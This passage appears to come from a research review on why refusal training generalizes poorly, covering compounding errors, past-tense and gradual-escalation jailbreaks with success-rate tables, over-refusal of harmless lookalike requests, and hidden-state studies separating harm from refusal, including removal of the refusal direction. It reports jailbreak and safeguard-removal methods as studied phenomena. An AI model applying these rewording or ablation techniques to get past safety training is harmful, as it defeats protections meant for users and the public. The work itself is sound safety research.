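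Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the result as

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 \varepsilon$$

where $J$ is the total cost over $T$ steps, with each step costing at most 1, $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\pi$ the learner, and $\varepsilon$ the learner's error rate in the situations that the expert meets.

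The square arises because one mistake leads to more. If a learner has a 1% chance of slipping at each step and gets everything wrong once it has slipped, it makes 0.53 errors on average over 10 steps. Over 50 steps it makes 10.9, about twenty times as many errors on a task five times as long. If the mistakes were independent, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.5.

To address this, Ross and colleagues propose training on the situations the learner gets itself into. In their method, DAgger, the learner acts, the expert gives the right action for each situation the learner reached, and the learner is trained again with those examples added to the data. If the expert could recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, the errors grow only in proportion to the length of the task. For refusal, this would mean writing good replies for conversations in which the model has already revealed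 too much.

*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that quadratic growth isn't inevitable even without that remedy. With the logarithmic loss, which developers also use to train language models, growth is linear if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation and the learner applies one rule at every step. If the expert's choices vary, as human writers' do, quadratic growth can return unless mistakes are recoverable. These results also assume that the learner can match the expert exactly.

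### How far the analogy with dialogue goes

The feedback itself does seem to carry over to language models. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running total, adding a number from a supplied list at each turn. They then changed the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, even though the conversation was the same length.

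Accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level even when every earlier answer was correct, so length alone had an effect. The effect of length almost disappeared in models with over 200 billion parameters, but the effect of past errors remained. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites a related 2025 finding that models don't recover after they go wrong in a conversation.

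Models that reason before they answer did much better. With reasoning turned on, Qwen3 models stayed accurate at turn 100 even when all their earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that the reasoning didn't refer back to those answers, which may be why the old mistakes had no influence. Reasoning this way would be less helpful against gradual drift, because a model has to look back over several messages to notice the drift.

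Dialogue departs from the theory in other ways. The theorem assumes that the learner works in the same environment as the expert, so it meets unfamiliar situations only after making a mistake. On an oblique path, the user can create an unfamiliar situation even if every reply so far has been acceptable. The theorem also adds up errors, whereas one complete set of harmful instructions may cause all the harm. And a model that has conceded something can still refuse at the next turn, while a car that has left the track must first get back to it.

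Salmani and Lewis's long conversations don't fit the simplest version of compounding either, in which one unsafe reply makes all later replies unsafe. For Llama-3.2-3B on the medical goal, a constant risk of about 15.5% per reply would explain the fall to 43% safe replies by the sixth reply. At that rate, only about 0.02% of the conversations would still be safe at the 51st reply, but the measured figure was 22%. Either many conversations recovered or some were much more resistant than others.

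### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

In 2023, Wei and colleagues gave two reasons why refusal training fails. One, which they call mismatched generalization, is that refusal training covers less than pretraining does. One of their examples is a request written in an unusual text encoding.

Competing objectives are the other half of the explanation. Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a user can write a message that puts these aims in conflict. Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 by adding harmless-looking instructions that made a typical refusal hard to write. The model then complied with some requests it should have refused. When they reversed the instructions, it didn't comply with any of the harmful requests in the test. The result therefore depended on what the instructions demanded, and extra text alone can't explain it.

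The distinction between mismatched generalization and competing objectives is still useful, though the models it was based on have been replaced. Sometimes a user gets a model to comply by repeating an open request. Gaps in the training examples can't easily explain this, because the wording hasn't changed. A conflict between helpfulness and safety can explain it, even if the model represents the harm accurately. The remedies also differ, since more varied examples should help with mismatched generalization, while competing objectives may require developers to change how training weighs helpfulness against safety.

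Wei and colleagues didn't expect larger models to solve either problem, because a larger model still has conflicting objectives and may gain new abilities faster than safety training can cover them. Later evidence is more encouraging. In *JMedEthicBench*, the larger models in each family were safer, although their developers may also have trained them more carefully.

### Why safe behavior may be harder to transfer

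Wider coverage may still not be enough if safe behavior is inherently harder to generalize. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) studied this in agents, which carry out tasks through a series of actions. They trained some agents to imitate a teacher that took safety into account and others to imitate one that ignored it, then gave them new tasks.

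In the language model experiment, a small Llama model learned from GPT-5.2 to manage customer records in a simulated web browser. The safe teacher took precautions such as warning the user about an invalid email address before continuing. On training tasks, the imitation error was about the same for both teachers, 16.5 with the safe one and 15.8 with the unsafe one. On new tasks, it rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher but only to 16.9 with the unsafe one. The gap was much wider for a simulated quadcopter, where the error on new targets was 25 with an unsafe teacher and 145 or 194 with a safe one, depending on the kind of safety.

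Slutzky and colleagues explain this with the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in a function's output and the change in input that produced it:

$$\mathrm{Lip}(f) = \sup_{V_1 \ne V_2} \frac{\lVert f(V_1) - f(V_2) \rVert}{\lVert V_1 - V_2 \rVert}$$

If the constant is large, two similar tasks can call for very different behavior, so examples of one reveal less about the other. For a simple class of control problems, the constant for safe control is provably at least some multiple of the constant for control without safety. That multiple can be arbitrarily large. It can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder, but the constant for safe control was consistently larger in simulations. In this setting, the safe student generalized far worse even when it matched its teacher perfectly on every training task.

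The result doesn't transfer directly to refusal, because the safe teachers carried out their tasks carefully rather than declining them, and the language model had only about a billion parameters. Imitation error measures the distance from the teacher's behavior, so a poor copy of a safe teacher may still cause less harm than a good copy of an unsafe one. But selective refusal is hard for the same reason the safe tasks are, since the model can't treat similar questions alike, as a model that always helps can. It has to give opposite answers to two questions that differ by a few words, and the same answer to a direct request and to a long conversation that looks nothing like it.

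## The view that models learn the wording of harmful requests

On the wording view, refusal training teaches a model which phrasings to refuse, and the model never has to learn what would make an answer harmful. This is plausible because the training data consist largely of short, openly worded requests. If the view is right, a model should answer harmful requests that lack the usual wording and refuse harmless requests that contain it.

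The case for this view is strongest when the same model refuses harmless requests and complies with harmful ones. A model that judged harm well but was too strict or too lax would mostly make one of these mistakes, and its developer could make that mistake less common by adjusting how strict the model is, though the other would become more common. A rule based on wording produces both mistakes. But so does poor judgment of harm, so the evidence has to show that the mistakes depend on the wording.

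The view also offers a simple explanation for splitting and gradual drift, two longer oblique paths that replace one alarming message with several milder ones. If wording is all that matters, the conversation helps only by making the final message mild, and that message should work about as well when a user sends it alone.

### Questions about the past

*Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) is the best-known test of this view. It used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set that covers ten kinds of harm. GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote each request 20 times as a question about the past, and the attack counted as successful if GPT-4 found harmful content in the reply to at least one rewrite. GPT-4o gave the harmful content for 1% of the requests when they were asked directly and 88% when they were reworded.

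The success rate on a single attempt, 57%, is a better measure of the rewording's effect than the rate over 20 attempts, because repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed. If every request had a 57% chance on each attempt, practically all 100 would have succeeded within 20 attempts. Twelve didn't, so the rewording worked very well on some requests and hardly at all on others.

| Model | Direct request | Question about the past | Question about the future |
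|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 25% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0% | 74% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 78% | 56% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Llama-3 8B did best, but it was also the only model with a long system prompt containing safety instructions. R2D2's developers had trained it to resist an attack that adds computer-generated text to a request, but that training didn't help against a change of tense.

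Questions about the future worked less well than questions about the past, though for most models they still worked far better than direct requests. The wording view can explain why both succeed, since both remove the usual phrasing. Both also turn instructions into questions, which may account for some of the effect. The wording view less easily explains why questions about the past work better. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that the training data may contain more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events, which would still be an explanation based on wording. They also suggest that a model may treat historical questions as more innocent, which would be a judgment about meaning.

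For most models, the rewording almost always worked on requests about hacking, fraud and economic harm, but less often on requests about harassment, disinformation and sexual content. Andriushchenko and Flammarion think the latter requests contain more conspicuous words, which remain after the change of tense and are enough to trigger a refusal. That explanation fits the wording view, but they didn't test it. They also noticed that the method worked less well when a request was for a specific piece of writing. A question about the past gets an account of what people did, which a judge looking for a finished text won't count as a success.

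They then tried to close the gap by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense rewrites of 50 of the requests, each paired with the same short refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They kept the number of refusal examples fixed and varied the number of ordinary conversations in the training mix from about 900 to about 19,300.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Success of past-tense questions | Over-refusal |
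|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 5% refusals in the training data, the attack stopped working completely, but the model also refused 22% of the harmless requests in a set matched to the harmful ones by topic. The training carried over to 50 requests the model hadn't been trained on, so it learned something more general than the 394 sentences. It may have learned that tense has no bearing on harm or, as the over-refusal suggests, to refuse anything on a sensitive subject. The over-refusal test wasn't built around harmless questions about the past, which would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

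Crescendo, a 2024 attack that escalates gradually over a conversation, sometimes ends with a question in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the past tense alone often gets the answer. If so, some of the success that researchers credit to long conversations comes from rewording that would have worked in one message.

### Tense in newer models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. OpenAI (2025) used 60 forbidden questions, each in about 20 variations. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 resisted most of them but were most vulnerable to past-tense questions. OpenAI's o3 resisted those better, while the older GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more consistently vulnerable to them. The exact ranking is doubtful because a manual review found that grader errors caused most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's reasoning models.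 Several older tricks had largely stopped working on the Claude models, so a model can become resistant to some tricks and remain vulnerable to past-tense questions.

A few months later, Said and Sani (2025) tested the leading models of the time in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*. They wrote 60 harmful requests about crimes and abuses familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes and homemade guns, and set each in the past, present, future and a more convoluted mixture of times. Native speakers also wrote a version of each in Hausa, a major West African language. The table gives the share of safe replies in English.

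| Model | Past | Present | Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 17% | 62% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 8% | 27% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15% | 40% | 57% |

Across both languages and all three models, 15.6% of replies were safe when the request was in the past tense, 40.0% in the present and 57.2% in the future. These rates aren't comparable with those from 2024, when the models refused nearly every direct request. Said and Sani's requests include some that models often help with however the user asks, such as exam cheating and tampering with electricity meters. The differences between tenses are more informative because the underlying request stays the same.

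In 2024, a question about the future made most models less safe than a direct request did, but here it made them safer. Questions about the past and the future are both unusual ways to ask for something harmful, so unfamiliar phrasing can't fully explain why they have opposite effects. Said and Sani propose that models have learned from text in general to treat history as educational and talk of the future as speculation. Answers about the future may also be vaguer, because nobody knows how people will commit fraud in ten years, and a judge may mark a vague answer as safe.

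Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the replies in this study. Human experts agreed with it on 86.7% of 270 sampled replies, and it missed some subtle harm. It also rated Gemini 3 Pro more favorably than GPT-4o did on a smaller sample. These errors matter for ranking the models, but they are hardly large enough to produce a fall from 40% to 16%.

Developers have since replaced all of these models, but the weakness lasted for well over a year after a widely read paper described it and showed that a few hundred examples could remove it. One reason may be that the same examples also made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse more harmless requests.

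### Harmless requests that set off a refusal

Over-refusal is the opposite failure, and it is easier to study because researchers can change a harmless prompt freely without having to judge whether an answer is dangerous enough to count as a failure.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that training a model to refuse a harmful prompt also teaches it to refuse the prompt's harmless parts. For instance, a request for help faking a customer testimonial is partly an ordinary request for help with a video. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from each prompt in a training set while keeping the harmless events, then kept only the rewritten prompts that GPT-4o would answer. They call these rewritten prompts refusal triggers.

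GPT-4o then rewrote each trigger at three levels. Level 1 changed only the wording, level 2 could drop one element of the content, and level 3 could drop several. Xue and colleagues fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which initially refused very little, on the original harmful prompts paired with refusals. They trained it both with and without ordinary questions and answers in the data. The table shows how often the model refused the harmless requests.

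| Harmless request | Before training | Trained on refusals only | Trained on a mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Level 1: same content, new words | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| Level 2: one element dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Level 3: several elements dropped | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The model trained on refusals alone refused nearly everything, so the last column is the useful one. The fall from 71.4% to 45.4% is evidence, as Xue and colleagues argue, that the model had tied refusal to the harmless parts of its training prompts. But almost none of the fall comes from level 1, where only the wording changes. If the model had tied refusal to exact words, a paraphrase should have broken the link. It seems instead to have learned to refuse the subjects and situations that go with harm, more than a particular vocabulary. This is still a shortcut in Geirhos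 and colleagues' sense, but a less shallow one than the name "wording view" suggests.

They also looked at hidden states, in a Llama 2 model trained on refusals alone. They took the hidden state at the last token of each request and compared requests by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

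For each harmless question in a separate test set, they averaged this figure over the layers from the 15th onward and found the most similar refusal triggers. The questions the model refused were closer to their nearest triggers than the questions it answered were to theirs. We would expect this if refusal spreads from the triggers to anything that resembles them, but also if the last token already reflects the coming refusal, because then any two requests that the model is about to refuse would look alike.

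A training experiment by Xue and colleagues gives firmer support. They replaced the roughly 22,000 ordinary questions in the mixture with 248 harmless requests based on the triggers. After training, the uncensored Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school math problems with the ordinary questions in the mixture, but only 1% with the trigger-based requests. On a set of general user questions, refusals fell from 57% to 21%. The model also became somewhat less safe, as attack success on one harmful test set rose from 1.4% to 8.0%, though it had been 86% before any refusal training. When the trigger-based requests were made less similar to the triggers, refusals of the general questions rose to between 55% and 60%. Additional data helped only when it included harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones. All these figures come from a search for typical refusal phrases, so they miss refusals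 in unusual words.

### The wording of the refusal itself

The training replies can encourage a shortcut too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) varied only the form of the refusal, keeping the harmful requests and the reasons for refusing them the same. They took models with no earlier instruction training and fine-tuned them on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. Depending on the version, the safety replies opened with a stock sentence of refusal, ended with it, or gave only the reason. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B on harmful requests from AdvBench and harmless lookalikes from XSTest.

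| Form of the training reply | Harmful requests answered | Harmless lookalikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then the reason | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2% | 60% |
| Reason only | 2% | 71% |
| Reason that names the requested action | 4% | 80% |

Removing the stock sentence raised the share of harmless questions that the model answered from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests didn't change on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on a second set. The content of the requests can't explain these changes, since every version used the same requests.

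The words "sorry" and "cannot" are only part of the problem. When Kim and Kim put a friendly thank-you in front of every reason instead of a refusal, the model answered only 44% of the lookalikes. It answered 55% when they used 15 different refusal sentences in place of one. An identical opening seems to be easy for the model to predict from superficial features of the request.

Their most direct test used five words with both harmful and harmless uses, such as "shoot". They trained five models, each to give the stock refusal only when a request contained one chosen word, and then asked each model 50 harmless questions for every word. The model trained on "shoot" answered 72% of the harmless questions about shooting, while the other models answered 88% to 90%. For "steal", the figures were 52% and 64% to 70%. The difference was smaller for "money", at 36% against 42%, or three questions.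 The researchers had trained this link between one word and refusal into the models with about 51 examples.

Kim and Kim also removed words from harmless questions to see which ones most affected the model's choice of first word. A risky-sounding word mattered most in 61% of the XSTest questions they inspected for the model trained with stock refusals, and in none for the model trained on reasons alone. The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion, because the first word is a weaker sign of whether the second model will refuse. Its refusals go straight to the reasons and can become clear later in the response, whereas stock refusals all begin the same way and have to be settled at the first word.

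Stock refusal phrases may already have some of their effect before refusal training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) reports that a model that has only been pretrained refuses both safe and unsafe requests when its reply starts with a short apology.

In Kim and Kim's experiments, models trained on reasons alone gave harmful answers almost as often as models trained with stock refusals. On four test sets that include adversarially phrased requests, the average rates were 20% and 21% for Llama, and 15% and 16% for Mistral. This counts against the strongest form of the wording view. If the same superficial rule caused over-refusal and let attacks succeed, the models trained on reasons alone, which rely on it less, should have resisted attacks noticeably better. The two kinds of mistake may have partly separate causes.

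### One word at a time

The most detailed evidence for the view comes from *Which Words a Model Fears*, which appeared in November 2026. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita studied eight open models with up to 27 billion parameters, changing one word at a time. They first added an unrelated harm word to the end of harmful requests that the models had answered before. Refusals rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model, although the request itself hadn't changed. One of the models showed this increase even though, in a separate chat, it could often pick out the added word as the one that didn't belong.

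Replacing one ordinary word with a harmless-sounding synonym in harmless requests that a model had refused lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word that the model didn't react to changed refusals by at most 2 points, so editing alone doesn't explain the drop.

To see what these words do inside the model, Zhang and colleagues combined 96 prompts with 24 pairs of words, one harmful and one neutral. For prompt $p$ and word pair $w$, they subtracted the hidden state with the neutral word from the one with the harm word, just before the reply begins, and split the difference into parts:

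$$D_{pw} = \mu + A_p + B_w + I_{pw}$$

Here $\mu$ is the change common to all prompts and words, $A_p$ depends on the prompt, $B_w$ depends on the word, and $I_{pw}$ is specific to each combination of prompt and word. In Qwen3.5-4B, $\mu$ made up 30% of the total squared length and $B_w$ made up 15%. So different harm words push the model in much the same direction. Subtracting that direction from the hidden states undid between 41% and 92% of the extra refusals, depending on the model, and adding it to unaltered requests caused new refusals.

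The remaining 55% depended on the prompt, alone or in combination with the word. A model that had only learned a list of forbidden words wouldn't show this dependence, because each word would have about the same effect in every prompt.

They then measured how far each of 71,583 English words pushed Qwen3.5-4B toward refusal. Sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes increased refusal most. The words that reduced it most named styles of writing, while the reassuring words the researchers had hand-picked, such as those about education or professional work, had no clear effect. They built similar tables for the other seven models. Sixty words were in the top 1% of all eight tables, but the tables agreed only moderately overall, which may be why a rewording that works on one model can fail on another.

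The evidence on harmful requests is more limited. The word that contributed most to a refusal usually named the harm, and for a quarter of the requests Zhang and colleagues could find no substitute that kept the meaning without sounding harmful. When they could replace the word, refusals fell by 8 to 23 points, but the measured harmfulness of the replies rose by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, so many of the replies that were no longer refusals evidently weren't very harmful. They also didn't test the models before refusal training, so they can't conclude that the training created this sensitivity to wording.

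Over-refusal can arise even without alarming words. In *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, depending on the examples that came before it. They then trained the networks to refuse one of the two tasks. When pretraining had mixed both tasks evenly from the start, the networks that learned them used one pathway for both, and early in refusal training they refused the permitted task too. When one task had dominated early in pretraining, the networks developed more separate pathways and refusals spread much less. These networks are very different from a chat model, but they show that refusal can spread from one skill to another because both use the same pathway, even if nothing in the wording links them.

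### Objections to the wording view

Refusal carries over to inputs that share almost no words with the training examples, most clearly in translation. *TukaBench* (2026) tested recent models on direct harmful requests in English and seven African languages. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 70% in English and between 69% and 79% in six of the African languages, but 49% in Amharic. Grok 4.3 was similarly steady. A rule about English vocabulary would have failed in every language except English. Claude Sonnet 5's refusal rate did fall, from 72% in English to 30% in Xhosa, though a reply that isn't a refusal may still be harmless, for instance because the model misunderstood the question. In Said and Sani's test, GPT-5.1 was less safe in Hausa than in English, while Claude Opus 4.5 was somewhat safer.

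A defender of the wording view can answer that the cues needn't be English words. Andriushchenko and Flammarion hypothesize that models represent the same idea similarly across languages but represent past and present differently, so training on one language carries over to others while training on one tense doesn't. If they're right, the cues are features of the model's internal representation, and cues become hard to distinguish from concepts.

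At least in small models, refusal depends mainly on whether a request is harmful rather than on whether it contains alarming words. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) varied the two independently and found that alarming words had a smaller effect, on harmless requests.

Another objection is that a historical question may really be less harmful than a request for instructions, in which case a model that answers it hasn't made a mistake. In one of the failures that OpenAI prints, the Claude models were asked how people promoted racism in the past and described segregation laws, propaganda and pseudoscience, which any good history textbook covers. In another example, though, o4-mini was asked how restaurants used to deceive health inspectors and gave detailed advice that would work just as well today. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw the same mixture with OpenAI's o1 models,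 whose answers the judge often counted as harmful even when they were too general to be of much use. For GPT-4o, the past-tense attack's success rate was 88% with GPT-4 as judge and 65% with Llama-3 70B. Disagreement about what counts as harm therefore explains some of the tense effect, but much of the jump from 1% to 65% remains unexplained.

Persistence is a problem for the view as well, since repeating an open request leaves all its cues in place.

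Sensitivity to wording doesn't show that a model lacks a concept of harm. Words are good evidence of what someone wants, so a sensible judge would use them. Suppose a model adds a score for harm to a score for alarming wording and refuses whenever the total is above 4.5. An openly worded harmful request might score 4 for harm and 4 for wording, so the model refuses it. If the request is reworded to sound harmless, it scores 4 and 0, and the model answers it. A harmless question with an alarming word scores 1 and 4, so the model refuses it. This model makes both of the mistakes the wording view predicts, even though its harm scores are all correct.

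Experiments that reword requests and count refusals can't distinguish a model that recognizes the harm but answers anyway from one that has learned only cues in the wording. Summaries of the o1 models' reasoning sometimes included a statement that a question might be harmful before the models answered it as history, which hints that the distinction is real. Because a written summary isn't a reliable record of what a model computes, a better test is to read the model's hidden states while it processes a reworded request that it is about to answer.

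## The view that models recognize harm but do not act on it

On this view, a model has a concept of harm before refusal training begins, probably from pretraining. Refusal training links that concept to refusal, but only for the kinds of request in the training examples. When a user rewords a request, the model may still represent it as harmful but answer it anyway.

The recognition view and the wording view predict different hidden states in a model that is about to answer a reworded harmful request. If the model has learned only cues in the wording, none of its hidden states should represent the request as harmful. If the recognition view is right, the hidden states should represent the request as harmful when the model finishes reading it, but not when the model settles on a reply.

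### Why the refusal direction looked like a harm signal

At first, researchers often treated harm and refusal as one direction, the one that Arditi and colleagues had found to control refusal. To remove it from a hidden state $\mathbf{x}$, they computed

$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{r}}\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$$

where $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The product $\hat{\mathbf{r}}^{\mathsf{T}}\mathbf{x}$ measures how far the hidden state extends along the direction, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. In the toy model with two numbers per token, $\hat{\mathbf{r}}$ is (1, 0). The harmful average of (3, 1) and the harmless average of (1, 1) both become (0, 1), so nothing is left to tell them apart.

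Removing the direction hardly changed the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, science and math, so it seemed to affect little besides refusal.

There were good reasons to think the direction represented harm. It came from contrasting harmful requests with harmless ones, and when Arditi and colleagues added it to a Gemma model's hidden states during a question about yoga, the model refused on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. They also studied an attack that adds computer-generated text to a request. In a small Qwen model, this text lowered the hidden states along the direction to about the level of harmless requests, whereas random text of the same length left them high.

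If the direction represents harm, the attack kept the model from recognizing it, but the model may have recognized the harm as well as before if the direction represents only the coming refusal. Arditi and colleagues left this open, warning that the direction might stand for "harm" or "danger", or might have no simple meaning. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later found several directions that control refusal independently, in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, so the idea of a single direction is also a simplification.

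### Requests that the model gets wrong

To separate harm from refusal, researchers need harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) based their study, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, on such mistakes by chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

The researchers had noticed that refusal seems to depend on the template markers that follow a request, even though the model has read the whole request by then. So they compared the hidden states at the last token of the instruction and at the last marker before the reply. At each one, they located a cluster of harmful requests that the model refused and a cluster of harmless requests that it answered. Then they checked which cluster was closer to the harmful requests that the model answered, and which was closer to the harmless requests that it refused.

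| Mistake | At the last token of the instruction | At the last marker before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model answers | Closer to refused harmful requests | Closer to answered harmless requests |
| Harmless request that the model refuses | Closer to answered harmless requests | Closer to refused harmful requests |

At the end of the instruction, the hidden states group by whether the request is harmful. A few tokens later, they group by what the model is about to do. The recognition view predicts this pattern, which appeared with undisguised requests.

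Zhao and colleagues then looked at disguised requests that the models had not refused. The refusal signal was weak overall, but the harm signal was still strong for some kinds of disguise. It was weaker for others, so even in this study, failed recognition may explain some of the successful attacks.

### The reply inversion test

Clusters show that information about harmfulness and information about refusal are present at different tokens, but not how either one affects the model. To test this, Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, and the models refused those requests. But adding the refusal direction has the same effect, so counting refusals can't distinguish the two directions.

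To separate recognizing harm from refusing, Zhao and colleagues used a reply inversion task that gives the two opposite answers. After each harmful or harmless request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and told it to reply "Certainly" if the request could and "No" if it couldn't. A model that recognizes a request as harmful should therefore reply "Certainly" instead of refusing.

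| Request | Usual answer | Change to the hidden states | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Add harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | No | Add refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Subtract harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Certainly | Add refusal direction | No |

The harmfulness direction behaves as a representation of harm should. Adding it makes a model refuse an ordinary request but answer "Certainly" when asked whether the request is harmful, so the direction can't just be pushing the model to refuse or to agree.

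The results for the refusal direction are harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues conclude that it produces words of refusal without changing the model's judgment of the request. But "refusal" in this test means answering "No", which is a cooperative reply to the question. Because the refusal direction pushes the model toward "No" in any case, a harmless request would still get "No" even if the direction had also made the request seem somewhat more harmful. The test therefore shows that the direction strongly affects word choice, but doesn't rule out an effect on judgment.

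Attempts to repeat the test have had mixed results. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that adding a harm direction reversed 33% of the judgments of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The figure for Llama-3.1-8B was 23% at first, but the harm direction reversed none in a stricter rerun that included random directions of the same size. Other evidence that harm and refusal are represented separately comes from a wider range of models. The harm and refusal directions are almost at right angles in GPT-OSS-20B, with a cosine of 0.16, and *HARC* reports the same general pattern in five model families.

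### Reading harm in requests that the model answered

If the harm signal is still present when a model fails to refuse, it should be usable for detecting harmful requests. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that classifies a request by where its hidden state falls among the clusters. They tested it on requests the model had failed to refuse, including persuasion prompts, which are reworded to give reasons for complying. On Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of the persuasion prompts, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier.

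For about three-quarters of these prompts, Qwen2's own hidden states marked the request as harmful, and Qwen2 answered it anyway. This is probably the most direct support for the recognition view. The remaining quarter looks more like a failure to recognize harm. Latent Guard also did well on harmless requests that the models had wrongly refused, so its high score on harmful prompts did not come from flagging everything. Across all the attacks in the test, it was about as good as Llama Guard 3 or somewhat better, with its clearest advantage on persuasion.

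The harm signal also persists after models stop refusing. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the models' behavior reversed but their internal signal for harm hardly changed. Reblitz-Richardson got a similar result by removing the refusal direction from Olmo 3. The model stopped refusing, and its accuracy at judging right and wrong changed by only two percentage points. Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1-8B, however, lowered that accuracy from 75% to 60%, so refusal and moral judgment are partly entangled in some models.

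In Zhao and colleagues' models, the harmfulness direction varied across categories of harm, while the refusal direction was more consistent. In an exploratory report on Olmo 3, Maruyama and Pace computed separate harmfulness directions for seven categories and found that they stayed distinct from early pretraining to the finished chat model. The directions for violence, drugs and financial crime were close together, and the one for privacy violations was well apart from the rest. If models represent harm as several related directions, refusal training may have to link each one to refusal, and a category with few training examples could end up with a weak link, though neither study tested this.

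### Where the concept comes from

In this view, refusal training mostly adds a response to harm that the model already represents. Weng, He and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* by comparing 18 models before and after post-training (all training after pretraining, including refusal training). The models came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 1 to 27 billion parameters.

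Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. Both add something to the hidden state. Weng and colleagues trained probes on these additions to see how well they distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. To measure refusal, they asked which words the model would favor if it had to choose its next word from a given hidden state $h$:

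$$\mathrm{RES}(h) = \log \sum_{r \in \mathcal{R}} e^{z_r(h)} - \log \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} e^{z_c(h)}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is a set of refusal words, $\mathcal{C}$ is a set of compliance words, and $z_w(h)$ is the score for word $w$. The expression equals zero when the two sets are equally likely, and each increase of 1 multiplies the odds of a refusal word by about 2.7. The change in its value across one part of a layer shows how far that part pushes the model toward refusing.

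The probes could already detect harm before post-training, and they didn't systematically improve afterward. But in all 18 models, post-training increased the difference between how strongly the MLPs pushed toward refusal on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 64% of that push, up from 23%. The comparison is imperfect because the chat models received their prompts inside a template and the pretrained models didn't, but the increase also appeared in all six pairs that received identical inputs. Post-training includes much more than refusal examples, so the result doesn't show which data caused the change.

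In six models that reason before answering, harm stayed readable throughout the reasoning, but the strong push toward refusal appeared only just before the answer began. This push was about as strong with reasoning turned off.

Reblitz-Richardson followed Olmo 3 through training and found the same order of events. The model's representation of moral content was almost complete by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated it but did not rebuild it. The refusal direction was mostly new. Its cosine with the direction that separated harmful from harmless requests in the pretrained model was 0.155, about twice what a matched random direction would give.

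*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) suggests that pretraining also affects where refusal fails. Chang, Kuo and colleagues started with 75 pretrained models of a billion parameters each, made from 25 text collections with three random seeds per collection. They gave every model the same post-training twice, with the examples in a different order each time, and tested the 150 resulting models on about 3,200 disguised harmful requests.

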